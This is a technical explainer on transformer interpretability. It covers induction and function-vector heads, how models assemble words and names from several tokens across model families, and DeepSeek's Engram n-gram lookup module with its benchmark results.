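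Early blocks can't predict much with so little context. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used a learned linear map to turn intermediate streams into predictions. In Pythia 6.9B, the top guess after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, versus about a third of the time after the last layer. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early guesses.

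In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the shortest context that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters need for a correct final prediction. They considered only tokens that the model predicted correctly from the full text, with a clear lead over the next candidate. For each one, they started with only the last 32 tokens and extended the context until the model made the same confident prediction. In long documents, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75 to 80% of these predictions.

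This result excludes predictions that the models got wrong or were unsure about, where distant context might have mattered more. The shortest window is also much longer than the n-grams in the other studies, and is long enough for an induction head to find a phrase from a few sentences earlier. When Vakilian and colleagues required the whole probability distribution to stay nearly the same, short windows sufficed less often, and some predictions needed almost the entire text.

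A model can also get worse at using short windows. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes, until it overfit. Its loss on the training text kept falling with the full context, but eventually rose when it could use only two to seven tokens. By memorizing long passages, the model had become worse at applying rules that work from a few words.

### Copying tokens and copying words

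Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads only from small models. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) removed them from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found two kinds of induction head. Token induction heads copy the next token, as in the two-layer circuit. Concept induction heads copy whole words and attend to a word's last token instead of its first.

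To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues used activation patching on multi-token words such as "waxwing", which one tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" should come next, a token head should raise the probability of "w". A head that already raises the probability of "ax" at this point is probably carrying the whole word. This effect was much weaker for random token sequences, so the heads do not simply copy several arbitrary tokens at once.

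The researchers then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages over unrelated text. In Llama-2-7b, this had the following effects:

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy random tokens | fails | little change |
| Copy English words | little change | little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | little change | much worse |

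After 32 of its 1,024 attention heads (all token induction heads) were ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat exactly. After the same ablation, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Both models could still retrieve the meaning of the earlier text, but not its exact wording. The separation between meaning and wording was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

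Removing only the heads with the highest scores can lead researchers to underestimate how much a mechanism contributes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses a model's weights to group heads that communicate with one another. Five heads that behaved like induction heads accounted for 60.8% of the model's ability to copy repeated random text. Removing their whole group eliminated nearly all of that ability, although removing any one of the group's other heads alone had almost no effect.

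Models also develop fewer induction heads when another component can copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives models with 1.7 billion parameters a dedicated copying component. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models and had 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

### Few-shot tasks

A few-shot prompt gives examples of a task and then a new case, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The answer, "Cairo", does not occur in the prompt, so a token induction head cannot copy it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task itself. They identified function-vector heads by averaging each head's output over many prompts for the same task, inserting the average into a prompt with shuffled answers, and measuring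 whether the correct answer became more likely.

Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Initially, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy, with function-vector heads having the larger effect. But the scores used to identify the two kinds are correlated, so the top induction heads include some that also carry function vectors. When the top 2% of function-vector heads were kept, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

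The conflict with the 2022 results comes mostly from the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues used the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with 345 million parameters or more, induction heads affected that difference more than function-vector heads did, though by a smaller margin in larger models. A model can therefore depend on induction heads to use repetition in a long text and on other heads to work out a task from examples.

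Induction heads could still be a necessary stage in learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by training billion-parameter models without loss on tokens that complete a word pair already in the context. Such tokens made up 31.7% of the training data. This method, called HAPAX, reduced accuracy at copying random sequences by 66%. In a control run, removing the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

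Accuracy on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying was as follows:

| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen as usual | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| None with the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model scored lower in the second row because it had sometimes repeated an answer from the examples. With those answers removed, both models learned the tasks at about the same point in training.

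This is good evidence against a strong dependence on induction heads, but HAPAX only weakened them, and the main comparison uses one run per method. The experiment also limits what we can conclude from Chen and colleagues' work, which influenced how early induction heads formed and found that the benefit from long contexts changed with them. Under HAPAX, few-shot ability developed even though the difference in loss between early and late tokens got worse over training.

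A broader definition of induction would give it a larger role. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes symbolic induction heads, which continue a pattern of abstract roles, such as A-B-A, instead of a sequence of particular tokens. Their outputs resemble function vectors. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, added function vectors to prompts without examples and raised accuracy to as much as 86%, so the vectors largely did what these heads normally do. The heads that matter most for few-shot tasks may therefore perform a kind of induction, but they don't compute an n-gram estimate, because they don't look for an earlier copy of the current token.

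### Does the model build a map or recall word pairs?

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, place 16 unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a four-by-four grid. They generate a text by moving from each word to a random neighbor. Llama-3.1-8B receives only this text, not the grid, and predicts each next word. After about a thousand words, it assigns a total probability of about 90% to the current word's neighbors.

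The model's internal states also change. The averages of the late-layer residual stream for each word form a grid when plotted along their two main directions of variation. The grid emerges shortly before accuracy rises, and Park and colleagues conclude that this reorganization allows the model to perform the task.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler account. Every word in the text is a neighbor of the word before it, so an induction head with k = 1 always retrieves a valid answer. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads reduced the probability the model assigned to valid neighbors from 0.90 to 0.40, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to 0.30. Removing 32 random heads reduced it only to about 0.85. The grid was still visible in the plot after the induction heads were removed, but not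 after the previous-token heads were removed.

Previous-token heads could produce the grid as a side effect. They add information about the preceding word, which is always a neighbor, so a word's average state contains a mixture of its neighbors. Arditi imitates this with random vectors by adding to each word's vector $e_i$ the average of its neighbors' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j$$

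If the original vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the mixed vectors of two adjacent words in the middle of the grid have a dot product of ¼ + ¼ = ½. Two diagonal words in the middle share two neighbors, so their dot product is 2 × ¼ × ¼ = ⅛. Words more than two steps apart still have a dot product of zero. Nearby words therefore end up closer together, and a plot of the mixed vectors shows the grid. Arditi notes that this account doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the text, since previous-token heads work from the beginning.

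Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether the model uses the grid by deleting the three dimensions of the residual stream that best capture it:

| What Ransome removed | Probability on valid neighbors |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 89% |
| Three random dimensions | 90% |
| The three grid dimensions | 70% |
| 32 previous-token heads | 28% |
| Those heads and the grid dimensions | 20% |

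Random guessing would give 18.8%. These dimensions clearly matter, so the grid isn't a mere side effect. But the drop from 89% to 70% doesn't show that the model uses the spatial arrangement, because the dimensions also help distinguish the 16 words from one another, and an induction head needs that information to find matches.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that both mechanisms operate together. They alternated between passages from a grid and from a ring and found the two structures in separate dimensions of the same residual stream. When they copied the final late-layer state from a grid text into a ring text, the model favored grid neighbors, including pairs that had never occurred in the ring text. They take this as evidence that the model does more than recall word pairs. However, the model could have seen those pairs in the grid text, and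 by a late layer the copied state may already have contained an induction head's prediction.

If the model had a usable map, it should be able to use it for other tasks. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open-weight models. The models did well when they had to continue the walk directly, but much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply. Their internal states reflected the grid just as clearly in both cases. An induction head would have the same difficulty, because the reply begins after formatting tokens, so the current token is no longer the last word of the walk.

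Lepori and colleagues also gave the models examples of a rule such as "move two places down" and asked them to apply it to a new word. Accuracy was at most about 40% on the four-by-four grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so applying the rule was not the main difficulty. These models had encoded the grid, but they could not reliably use it for anything except predicting the next step of the walk.

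## How language models assemble words and names from several tokens

A concept induction head can copy "waxwing" as a unit only if detokenization has already combined the word's tokens. Detokenization happens mostly at the word's last token, the first position that can attend to all of them. The individual tokens often have little to do with the word's meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

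Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the last token comes to represent the whole word. They took the residual stream at the last piece of a word in Llama-2-7b, inserted it as a single vector into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote out the whole word. It did so for 64% of multi-token words with vectors from layers 5 to 7. No layer's vector worked for 22.6% of the words. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, and that the 22.6% may be missing from it. The test could also fail on some words that the model does recognize.

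### Words split on purpose

To find out which components build a word from several tokens, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, artificially split English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, for example "table" into "ta" and "ble". They ran both versions through the model and compared their residual streams just after the second-to-last block, using the stream at the single token as a reference for the stream at the last piece. They call the cosine similarity between the two the split's canonicity.

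In Llama-2-7b, 8,933 words are suitable. The same word can succeed or fail depending on where the split falls:

| Word | Good split | Canonicity | Poor split | Canonicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 |
| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 |
| gender | g + ender | 0.98 | ge + nder | 0.36 |

Some of the poor splits look more natural to a human reader. But after "show" and "n", the model's top prediction for the next token is "ights", as if "n" were the start of "nights".

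Canonicity is an imperfect measure of success, because a model could represent a split word differently from the intact word and still use it correctly. But splits with higher canonicity more often led to the same prediction as the intact word. The most likely next token matched in 78% of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and in 24% among the lowest fifth.

### Separating attention from the MLP

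Busigin and Pinter then paired good splits with poor ones that had exactly one token in common:

- **The last token is shared**, as in "po + or" (0.91) and "err + or" (0.48). Both runs start with the same vector at the last position, so any difference there must come from the first token through attention.
- **The first token is shared**, as in "fo + lder" (0.94) and "fo + od" (0.51). Attention brings nearly the same information from "fo" in both runs, so the difference must come from the last token and how the model processes it.

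With activation patching, they copied one component's output at the last position from the good run into the poor run. They then measured how far this moved the poor run toward the good run's word. If the output comes from "po + or" and goes into "err + or", 0% means the late residual stream is no closer to "poor" than before, and 100% means it is as close as in the "po + or" run. Averaged over more than 6,000 pairs of each kind, the results for Llama-2-7b were:

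| Shared token | Attention output, second block | MLP output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 53% | at most 28%, in the third block |
| First | 1% | 53%, in the second block |

When the last token is shared, the attention layer of the second block has the largest effect of any single component, and nothing before it has any effect. (The paper counts blocks from zero, so it calls the second block "Layer 1".)

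The patch changes predictions as well as similarity. The poor run's top next-token prediction matched that of the good run's intact word in 3.5% of cases without the patch and 27.6% with it. The good run itself matched in 60.4% of cases. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word gave a match rate of only 3.9%.

Attention in the second block also connects whole words, but the effect is much smaller. For sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words.

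The 53% for the MLP is harder to interpret. The MLP output in "fo + lder" would carry information about "lder" whatever came before it, so copying it into "fo + od" could pull the result toward "folder" even if the MLP had not combined the two pieces. Kaplan and colleagues provide better evidence that MLPs produce whole words. They gave Llama-2-7b misspelled words, which the tokenizer breaks into pieces, and compared the MLP outputs at the last piece with the input embeddings of intact words. In 70% of cases, the output of some MLP was closest to the correctly spelled word, usually a few layers before the residual stream matched that word.

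### A weak signal and a strong transformation

Most of the attention signal comes from three of the second block's 32 heads. In the experiments by Busigin and Pinter, the strongest head alone closed 17% of the gap and the other two together closed 7%, but all three closed 39%, so they reinforce one another. The effect came almost entirely from the value vectors at the first token. Patching the heads' queries, keys or attention patterns had almost no effect. The heads therefore attend to much the same place in both runs but copy different information from it.

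These heads add very little of the finished word. Their output has an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the intact word's embedding, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. The output is also not a general sign that the pieces form a word, because "fo + lder" and "fo + od" receive almost the same signal and only one of them succeeds.

The MLP combines this signal with the local token. When Busigin and Pinter zeroed the second block's MLP output at the last piece, canonicity in the good splits fell from 0.95 to 0.78, a larger drop than for any later block's MLP. Removing the first block's MLP output caused a similar drop, so some of the preparation happens before the model combines the pieces.

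How the MLP does this is in dispute. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieval from the inner lexicon. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5% of layers. The share of words readable from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had little effect. This test is partly circular, since they removed the same outputs in which they had found the word. Their other test avoids that problem by asking the model for the capitals of countries whose names had been split. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they removed the matching outputs, and to 74% when they removed random ones.

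Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the MLP performs a discrete lookup, because they found no threshold when they scaled its output. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as they increased the output from zero to its normal strength, and fell when they increased it further. But scaling the output doesn't test how the MLP produced it, since a vector retrieved from a table would also have a gradual effect if scaled the same way. Varying the MLP's input would be a better test.

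The two accounts are also more similar than they sound, because Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several stored vectors and may retrieve the same word in more than one layer. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in most of six models, the geometry of composed words resembles that of the sums of their pieces' vectors. This result fits gradual combination better than lookup, but it does not show that the models compute words by addition.

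### How attention picks out the right piece

The paired splits can't show how a head recognizes which tokens belong together, because both members of a pair are real words. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied this in the first block of GPT-2 small, using only the weights. At that point, the residual stream at position i is the token's embedding $e_i$ plus a learned position vector $p_i$. The attention score therefore multiplies out into six terms, three of which matter most for detokenization:

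$$\text{score}_{ij}=\underbrace{\frac{e_iAe_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{\text{which tokens}}+\underbrace{\frac{p_iAp_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}}_{\text{which positions}}+\text{three other terms}$$

Here A combines the head's query and key matrices, b comes from its query bias, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations that layer normalization divides by.

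The first term is a stored table of token pairs, like the query-key tables of one-layer models. When the current token is "iens", one head gives its highest score among all 50,257 tokens to "sap" and its second highest to "Al", forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top-scoring tokens include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Kamoda and colleagues compared these scores with bigram counts from web text on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. This head averaged 0.88, while another head, which mostly favors copies of the current token, scored 0.40.

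One of the two position terms rises steadily toward later positions, and the other rises and falls in waves. After the softmax, their sum concentrates attention on the tokens just before the current one. A head that also favors likely partners of the current token gives most weight to those nearby.

A single-token word doesn't need to be merged with its neighbor, and the analysis doesn't explain how the head avoids doing so. Kaplan and colleagues did observe that in the first two layers of Llama-2-7b, the last token of a two-token word attends to the token before it much more than a single-token word attends to its predecessor. In later layers it attends to that token less.

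### Longer words and relays

If a word has more than two tokens, information from the first must cross more positions to reach the last. Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six tokens and built pairs that differ only in the first token, such as "ant + ic + ipa + tion" and "part + ic + ipa + tion". Testing one block at a time, they copied the entire residual stream after that block at the last position from the good run into the poor one, and recorded when this closed at least 80% of the gap.

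In Llama-2-7b, two-token words reached this point after the third block, three-token words after the sixth, and six-token words after the seventh. The third token adds about three layers, and each further token adds less than one. The distance to the differing token also matters, since four blocks were enough when three-token words differed in the middle token instead of the first.

By these depths, the last position has the information it needs, but the word is not yet fully formed. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with artificially split words, the last piece's vector matched the intact word's input embedding most often around layer 15, in more than 80% of cases. The later blocks still transform the vector, but can do so with little more information from the first token.

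The middle tokens help carry the signal. To show this, Busigin and Pinter replaced the residual stream at a middle position in a good run with the one from the poor run. The token at that position is the same in both runs, so the replacement changes only what the position has picked up from the first token. In five-token words, each middle position mattered for only two or three blocks, and this window came about one block later with each position to the right. The timing was the same in shorter words.

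Replacing all the middle positions at once, after the third block, lowered canonicity by 9% in three-token words and by 21% in five-token words. The 21% drop understates the effect, because even a complete failure leaves considerable similarity. In two-token pairs, the poor run's similarity to the good run's word is already about 0.43. For five-token words, the joint drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately, so when one relay fails, the others partly compensate.

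A relay that moves a signal one token per layer, like Svete and Cotterell's, would need another layer for every added token. The trained model needs fewer layers, probably because several middle positions pass the signal along in parallel.

All these examples are English words that were split artificially. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, found similar intermediate steps in words that the tokenizer itself splits. Qwen3-30B-A3B receives "Layla" as "L", "ay" and "la". With a repetition test like the one by Kaplan and colleagues, they could read "Lay" from the position of "ay" after the first layer, and "Layla" from the position of "la" after the fifth. Prefixes also merged step by step in other languages, including Gujarati. Some of these languages require far more merging than English. Odia, for example, takes about ten times as many tokens for the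 same text.

### Words from single characters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, took splitting to its limit and gave models their input one character at a time. They counted a normal token as recovered if it was among the five best matches for the residual stream at any position. On a set of school science questions, the best layer of each model gave these results:

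| Model | Normal tokens recovered | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | −3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | −35.8 points |

Removing the recovered tokens' directions from the residual stream lowered accuracy substantially when the removal began in the early layers and much less when it began later. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers reduced recovery in all three models. Both results agree with the evidence from two-token words.

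The differences between models are harder to explain. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers, which may be why its high final score didn't help. But Qwen recovered barely half at its best layer and still lost almost no accuracy. Qwen may represent many words in a form that doesn't resemble the normal tokens, and canonicity could miss such forms too.

### Depth depends on positional encoding

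Busigin and Pinter repeated the main tests on twelve models and found both steps in all of them. The MLPs' contribution always peaked while attention was still reading the first token or just afterward. The number of blocks this took varied widely, and positional encoding was the only design feature that correlated with the variation.

Six of the models use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Five use learned absolute positions. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers the score of a token in proportion to its distance. The paper's summary is that rotary models need 1 to 5 layers and learned-absolute models 5 to 10, counting from zero. Counted from one, the gap is at least 80% closed after the following block:

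| Model | Encoding | Blocks in model | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | rotary | 26 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7b | rotary | 32 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Pythia 410M | rotary | 24 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 16 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 30 | 6 | 11 | 18 |
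| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 24 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| OPT 1.3B | learned | 24 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-2 large | learned | 36 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned | 32 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

At every word length, the slowest rotary model needs fewer blocks than the fastest learned-absolute one. Size doesn't explain this, because the three Pythia models need the same number of blocks at each length even though the largest has 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. BLOOM is close to the rotary models for two-token words but as slow as GPT-2 XL for four-token words.

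The evidence is only a correlation, since no two of these models differ in positional encoding alone. GPT-J and GPT-Neo come fairly close because they share a tokenizer and training corpus, but GPT-J is more than four times as large. GPT-J needs two blocks for two-token words, while GPT-Neo needs six. The paired splits are also less clearly distinct in some models than in others, since they had to differ in canonicity by at least 0.30 in Llama-2-7b but only 0.05 in GPT-Neo.

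Busigin and Pinter suggest that a rotary head can attend sharply to the previous position as early as the second block, whereas a model with learned absolute positions must first compute which position that is. They did not test this, but it fits what other researchers found in GPT-2 small, whose first precise previous-token head is in the fifth block. The first-block heads that Kamoda and colleagues describe generally attend more to nearby tokens, which is not enough to single out one position reliably.

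By the depths in the table, the residual stream already shows whether the model has succeeded. For two-token words in Llama-2-7b, Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average residual stream of poor splits from that of good splits, both taken after the third block. Projecting new splits onto the resulting direction separated good from poor with a score of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They used only the best and worst fifths of the splits, which made the task easier.

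### What happens to the individual tokens

The separate tokens of a word become harder to find at its last position as that position takes on the word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the current token and its neighbors from the residual stream of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers for both the current token and the preceding ones. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes would become less accurate at identifying both "Star" and "Wars". Accuracy didn't drop this way at tokens that aren't the last in a name, such as "Star".

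Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure, but the probes show only that the tokens are no longer present in their usual form. In the repetition test by Kaplan and colleagues, the vector from the last position was enough for Llama-2-7b to write out every piece of most multi-token words. The model can therefore recover a word's tokens from this vector, even if a linear probe can't. By contrast, the constructions for matching k tokens keep each token of the window in its own slot or in a sum that preserves its position.

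Erasure is also a poor way to list the words in a model's lexicon. Feucht and colleagues scored each sequence by how much the probes' confidence in its tokens fell between the second and tenth blocks, and subtracted any drop for tokens outside the sequence. From 500 Wikipedia articles, this recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8b, it recovered about 900, of which only 5% were multi-token words or names. Many of the others were longer units, such as "gold medalists", perhaps because that model has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary and splits fewer words. In both models, the method missed nearly all the multi-token words in the articles.

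### "Diana, Princess of Wales"

Names can span several words, each with a meaning of its own. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, followed one through the early layers of Vicuna 13B. They gave the model only the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and took the residual stream at its last token. They then inserted this vector into a second prompt, which listed a few subjects with short descriptions and ended with a placeholder for the next subject. The model's continuation served as a description of whatever the vector represented:

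| Layer | What the model described |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | a country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | a country in Europe |
| 4 | a title held by queens |
| 5 | the title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles |

The last token first represents "Wales" alone, then the title "Princess of Wales", and only in the sixth layer the full name. "Alexander the Great" follows a similar sequence, producing descriptions of Great Britain and the Great Depression before one of the right person.

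Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the model keeps processing the vector after they insert it, so the description may include information that the vector did not contain. In the last row, the model could have supplied Diana's name from the title alone, because she is probably the best-known Princess of Wales. Running the same test on "Catherine, Princess of Wales" would help rule this out.

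For a broader test, they compared the model's descriptions of 200 popular and 200 obscure subjects with those on Wikipedia. The match improved over the first five layers and then slowly declined, possibly because the placeholder from the second prompt interfered with insertions at later layers. Descriptions of obscure subjects were much worse throughout.

Other evidence makes it doubtful that models complete names at a fixed point. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that switched off one attention layer or MLP at a time in Phi-2. Only switching off parts of the first block noticeably affected the representation of a name, and the researchers found no clear place where the model completes it. However, switching off one component at a time can miss work that several blocks share, and the relays in split words show that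 blocks can back each other up. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) regard this early-layer work on common names as wasteful and propose replacing it with a lookup.

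## Engram: adding an n-gram table to a transformer

In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek proposed Engram, a module that lets a transformer look up vectors for short phrases, such as "Princess of Wales", in a table. If early blocks use some of the model's depth to rebuild common phrases, the table should free that depth, and the model should behave as if it had more blocks.

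### From token IDs to the residual stream

Suppose the text is "a photo of the Milky Way", with one token per word, and the module sits in block 2. At the position of "Way", it works as follows:

1. It normalizes the token IDs, so that tokens differing only in capitalization or a leading space, such as "Apple" and " apple", get the same ID. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It forms two keys from the last two and the last three tokens, "milky way" and "the milky way".
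3. Eight hash functions for each key convert it into row numbers in eight separate tables.
4. It fetches the 16 rows, each a learned vector, and joins them into one vector $e_t$.
5. A gate between 0 and 1 scales the result to fit the current context.
6. The module adds the scaled result to the residual stream, just before the block's attention layer.

Cheng and colleagues call the keys 2-grams and 3-grams. Both include the current token, so they are windows of k = 2 and k = 3 for predicting the next token. The rows contain vectors trained along with the rest of the network, not continuation probabilities like those of a classical n-gram model. Later blocks can use these vectors for any purpose.

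Hashing keeps the tables to a manageable size. With about 99,000 normalized IDs, there are 9.8 billion possible pairs and nearly 10¹⁵ possible triples. Svete and Cotterell's exact construction needs a unit for every window, but in Engram many keys share a row. Two keys that collide in one table will almost always map to different rows in the other seven, so their joined vectors still differ.

The gate compares the fetched vector with the current stream vector $h_t$:

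$$\alpha_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h_t)\cdot\text{norm}(W_Ke_t)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad h_t\leftarrow h_t+\alpha_t\,W_Ve_t$$

Here $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, and norm scales a vector of d numbers to length √d. Ignoring the learned adjustments in norm, the gate depends on √d times the cosine between the two vectors. With d = 2,560, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07, so slight agreement or disagreement with the context is enough to open or close the gate. The gate helps with hash collisions and with ambiguous phrases such as "the bank", which can mean a company or the side of a river.

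In these models the residual stream has four parallel branches, each with its own $W_K$ and therefore its own gate. The original module also has a short convolution, which mixes in the gated vectors from three, six and nine positions back. Since each vector represents up to three tokens, the output can depend on the last twelve tokens. Removing the convolution made the loss only marginally worse.

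The row numbers depend only on the input tokens, so no attention head has to collect the window. But the rows stay fixed after training, so they can't store what followed an invented word earlier in the current text. The model still needs induction heads for that.

### A comparison at equal size

The main baseline is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each block has many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For the Engram model, Cheng and colleagues cut the selectable experts per block from 72 to 55 and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for tables in blocks 2 and 15 of 30. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion of them per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

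| | Baseline | Engram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts, many about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but its results table gives 3.0. Simple factual recall improved less than reasoning, even though a lookup table might seem most useful for recall. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign that the table frees computation for harder tasks.

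The tables can't replace the experts altogether. In smaller models, the loss was lowest when the tables held 20 to 25% of the parameters left unused for any given token. When the tables held about 60%, the models did no better than the baseline.

The biggest difference appeared after further training on texts of 32,768 tokens. In one test, where the model must retrieve all of several facts hidden in a long text, the baseline scored 84.2% and the Engram model 97.0%. To check whether lower loss alone explained this, Cheng and colleagues took an earlier Engram checkpoint whose loss before the long-text training matched the finished baseline's. This checkpoint also scored 97.0%, and it scored 87.2% at tracking variables through a long text, compared with the baseline's 77.0%. On the easiest test, with a single hidden fact, this checkpoint scored slightly lower than the baseline, 97.6% against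 100%.

Their explanation is that the tables handle local patterns, which leaves attention free for distant text. The scores are compatible with this but don't show what the attention heads were doing. Smaller models have not reproduced the gain. In *FactorEngram*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added their own version of Engram to ordinary transformers with 340 million and 1 billion parameters. On the hardest of three retrieval tests, accuracy fell from 22.1% to 15.0% in the smaller model and from 25.7% to 16.6% in the larger one. In the larger model, two billion extra table parameters also didn't improve the perplexity on Wikipedia text (15.60, compared with 15.57 without them). One possible reason is that an ordinary transformer has a single residual stream. Cheng and colleagues found that separate gates for their model's four branches were among the three design choices that mattered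 most.

*Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without Engram at equal numbers of trainable parameters, as the DeepSeek comparison did, and found only small differences. With 2.8 billion parameters, the average score over nine benchmarks was 52.43 with Engram and 51.95 without it. With 0.92 billion, it was 45.03 with Engram and 45.62 without it. Engram's lower average at the smaller size comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which it scored nine points lower. Over the other eight benchmarks, it averaged about half a point higher.

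### Evidence that the table saves depth

Cheng and colleagues used two methods to look for saved depth in the 27-billion-parameter models. First, they applied the unembedding to the residual stream after every block and measured how far each resulting prediction was from the model's final one. The Engram model's predictions got close to its final one sooner, with the largest difference in the early blocks.

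After "the Milky", a table row can raise the logit of "Way" directly, as a stored n-gram would. This improves the early prediction even if the later blocks do nothing new, so earlier convergence doesn't necessarily mean that the model has spare layers.

The other method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models block by block. For a set of inputs, it takes the dot product between every pair of residual-stream vectors at one block of one model, does the same for a block of the other model, and measures how closely the two sets of dot products agree. Let $S_{ij}$ be this similarity between baseline block i and Engram block j. The researchers then estimated which baseline depth block j corresponds to:

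$$a_j=\frac{\sum_{i\in I_j}S_{ij}\,i}{\sum_{i\in I_j}S_{ij}}$$

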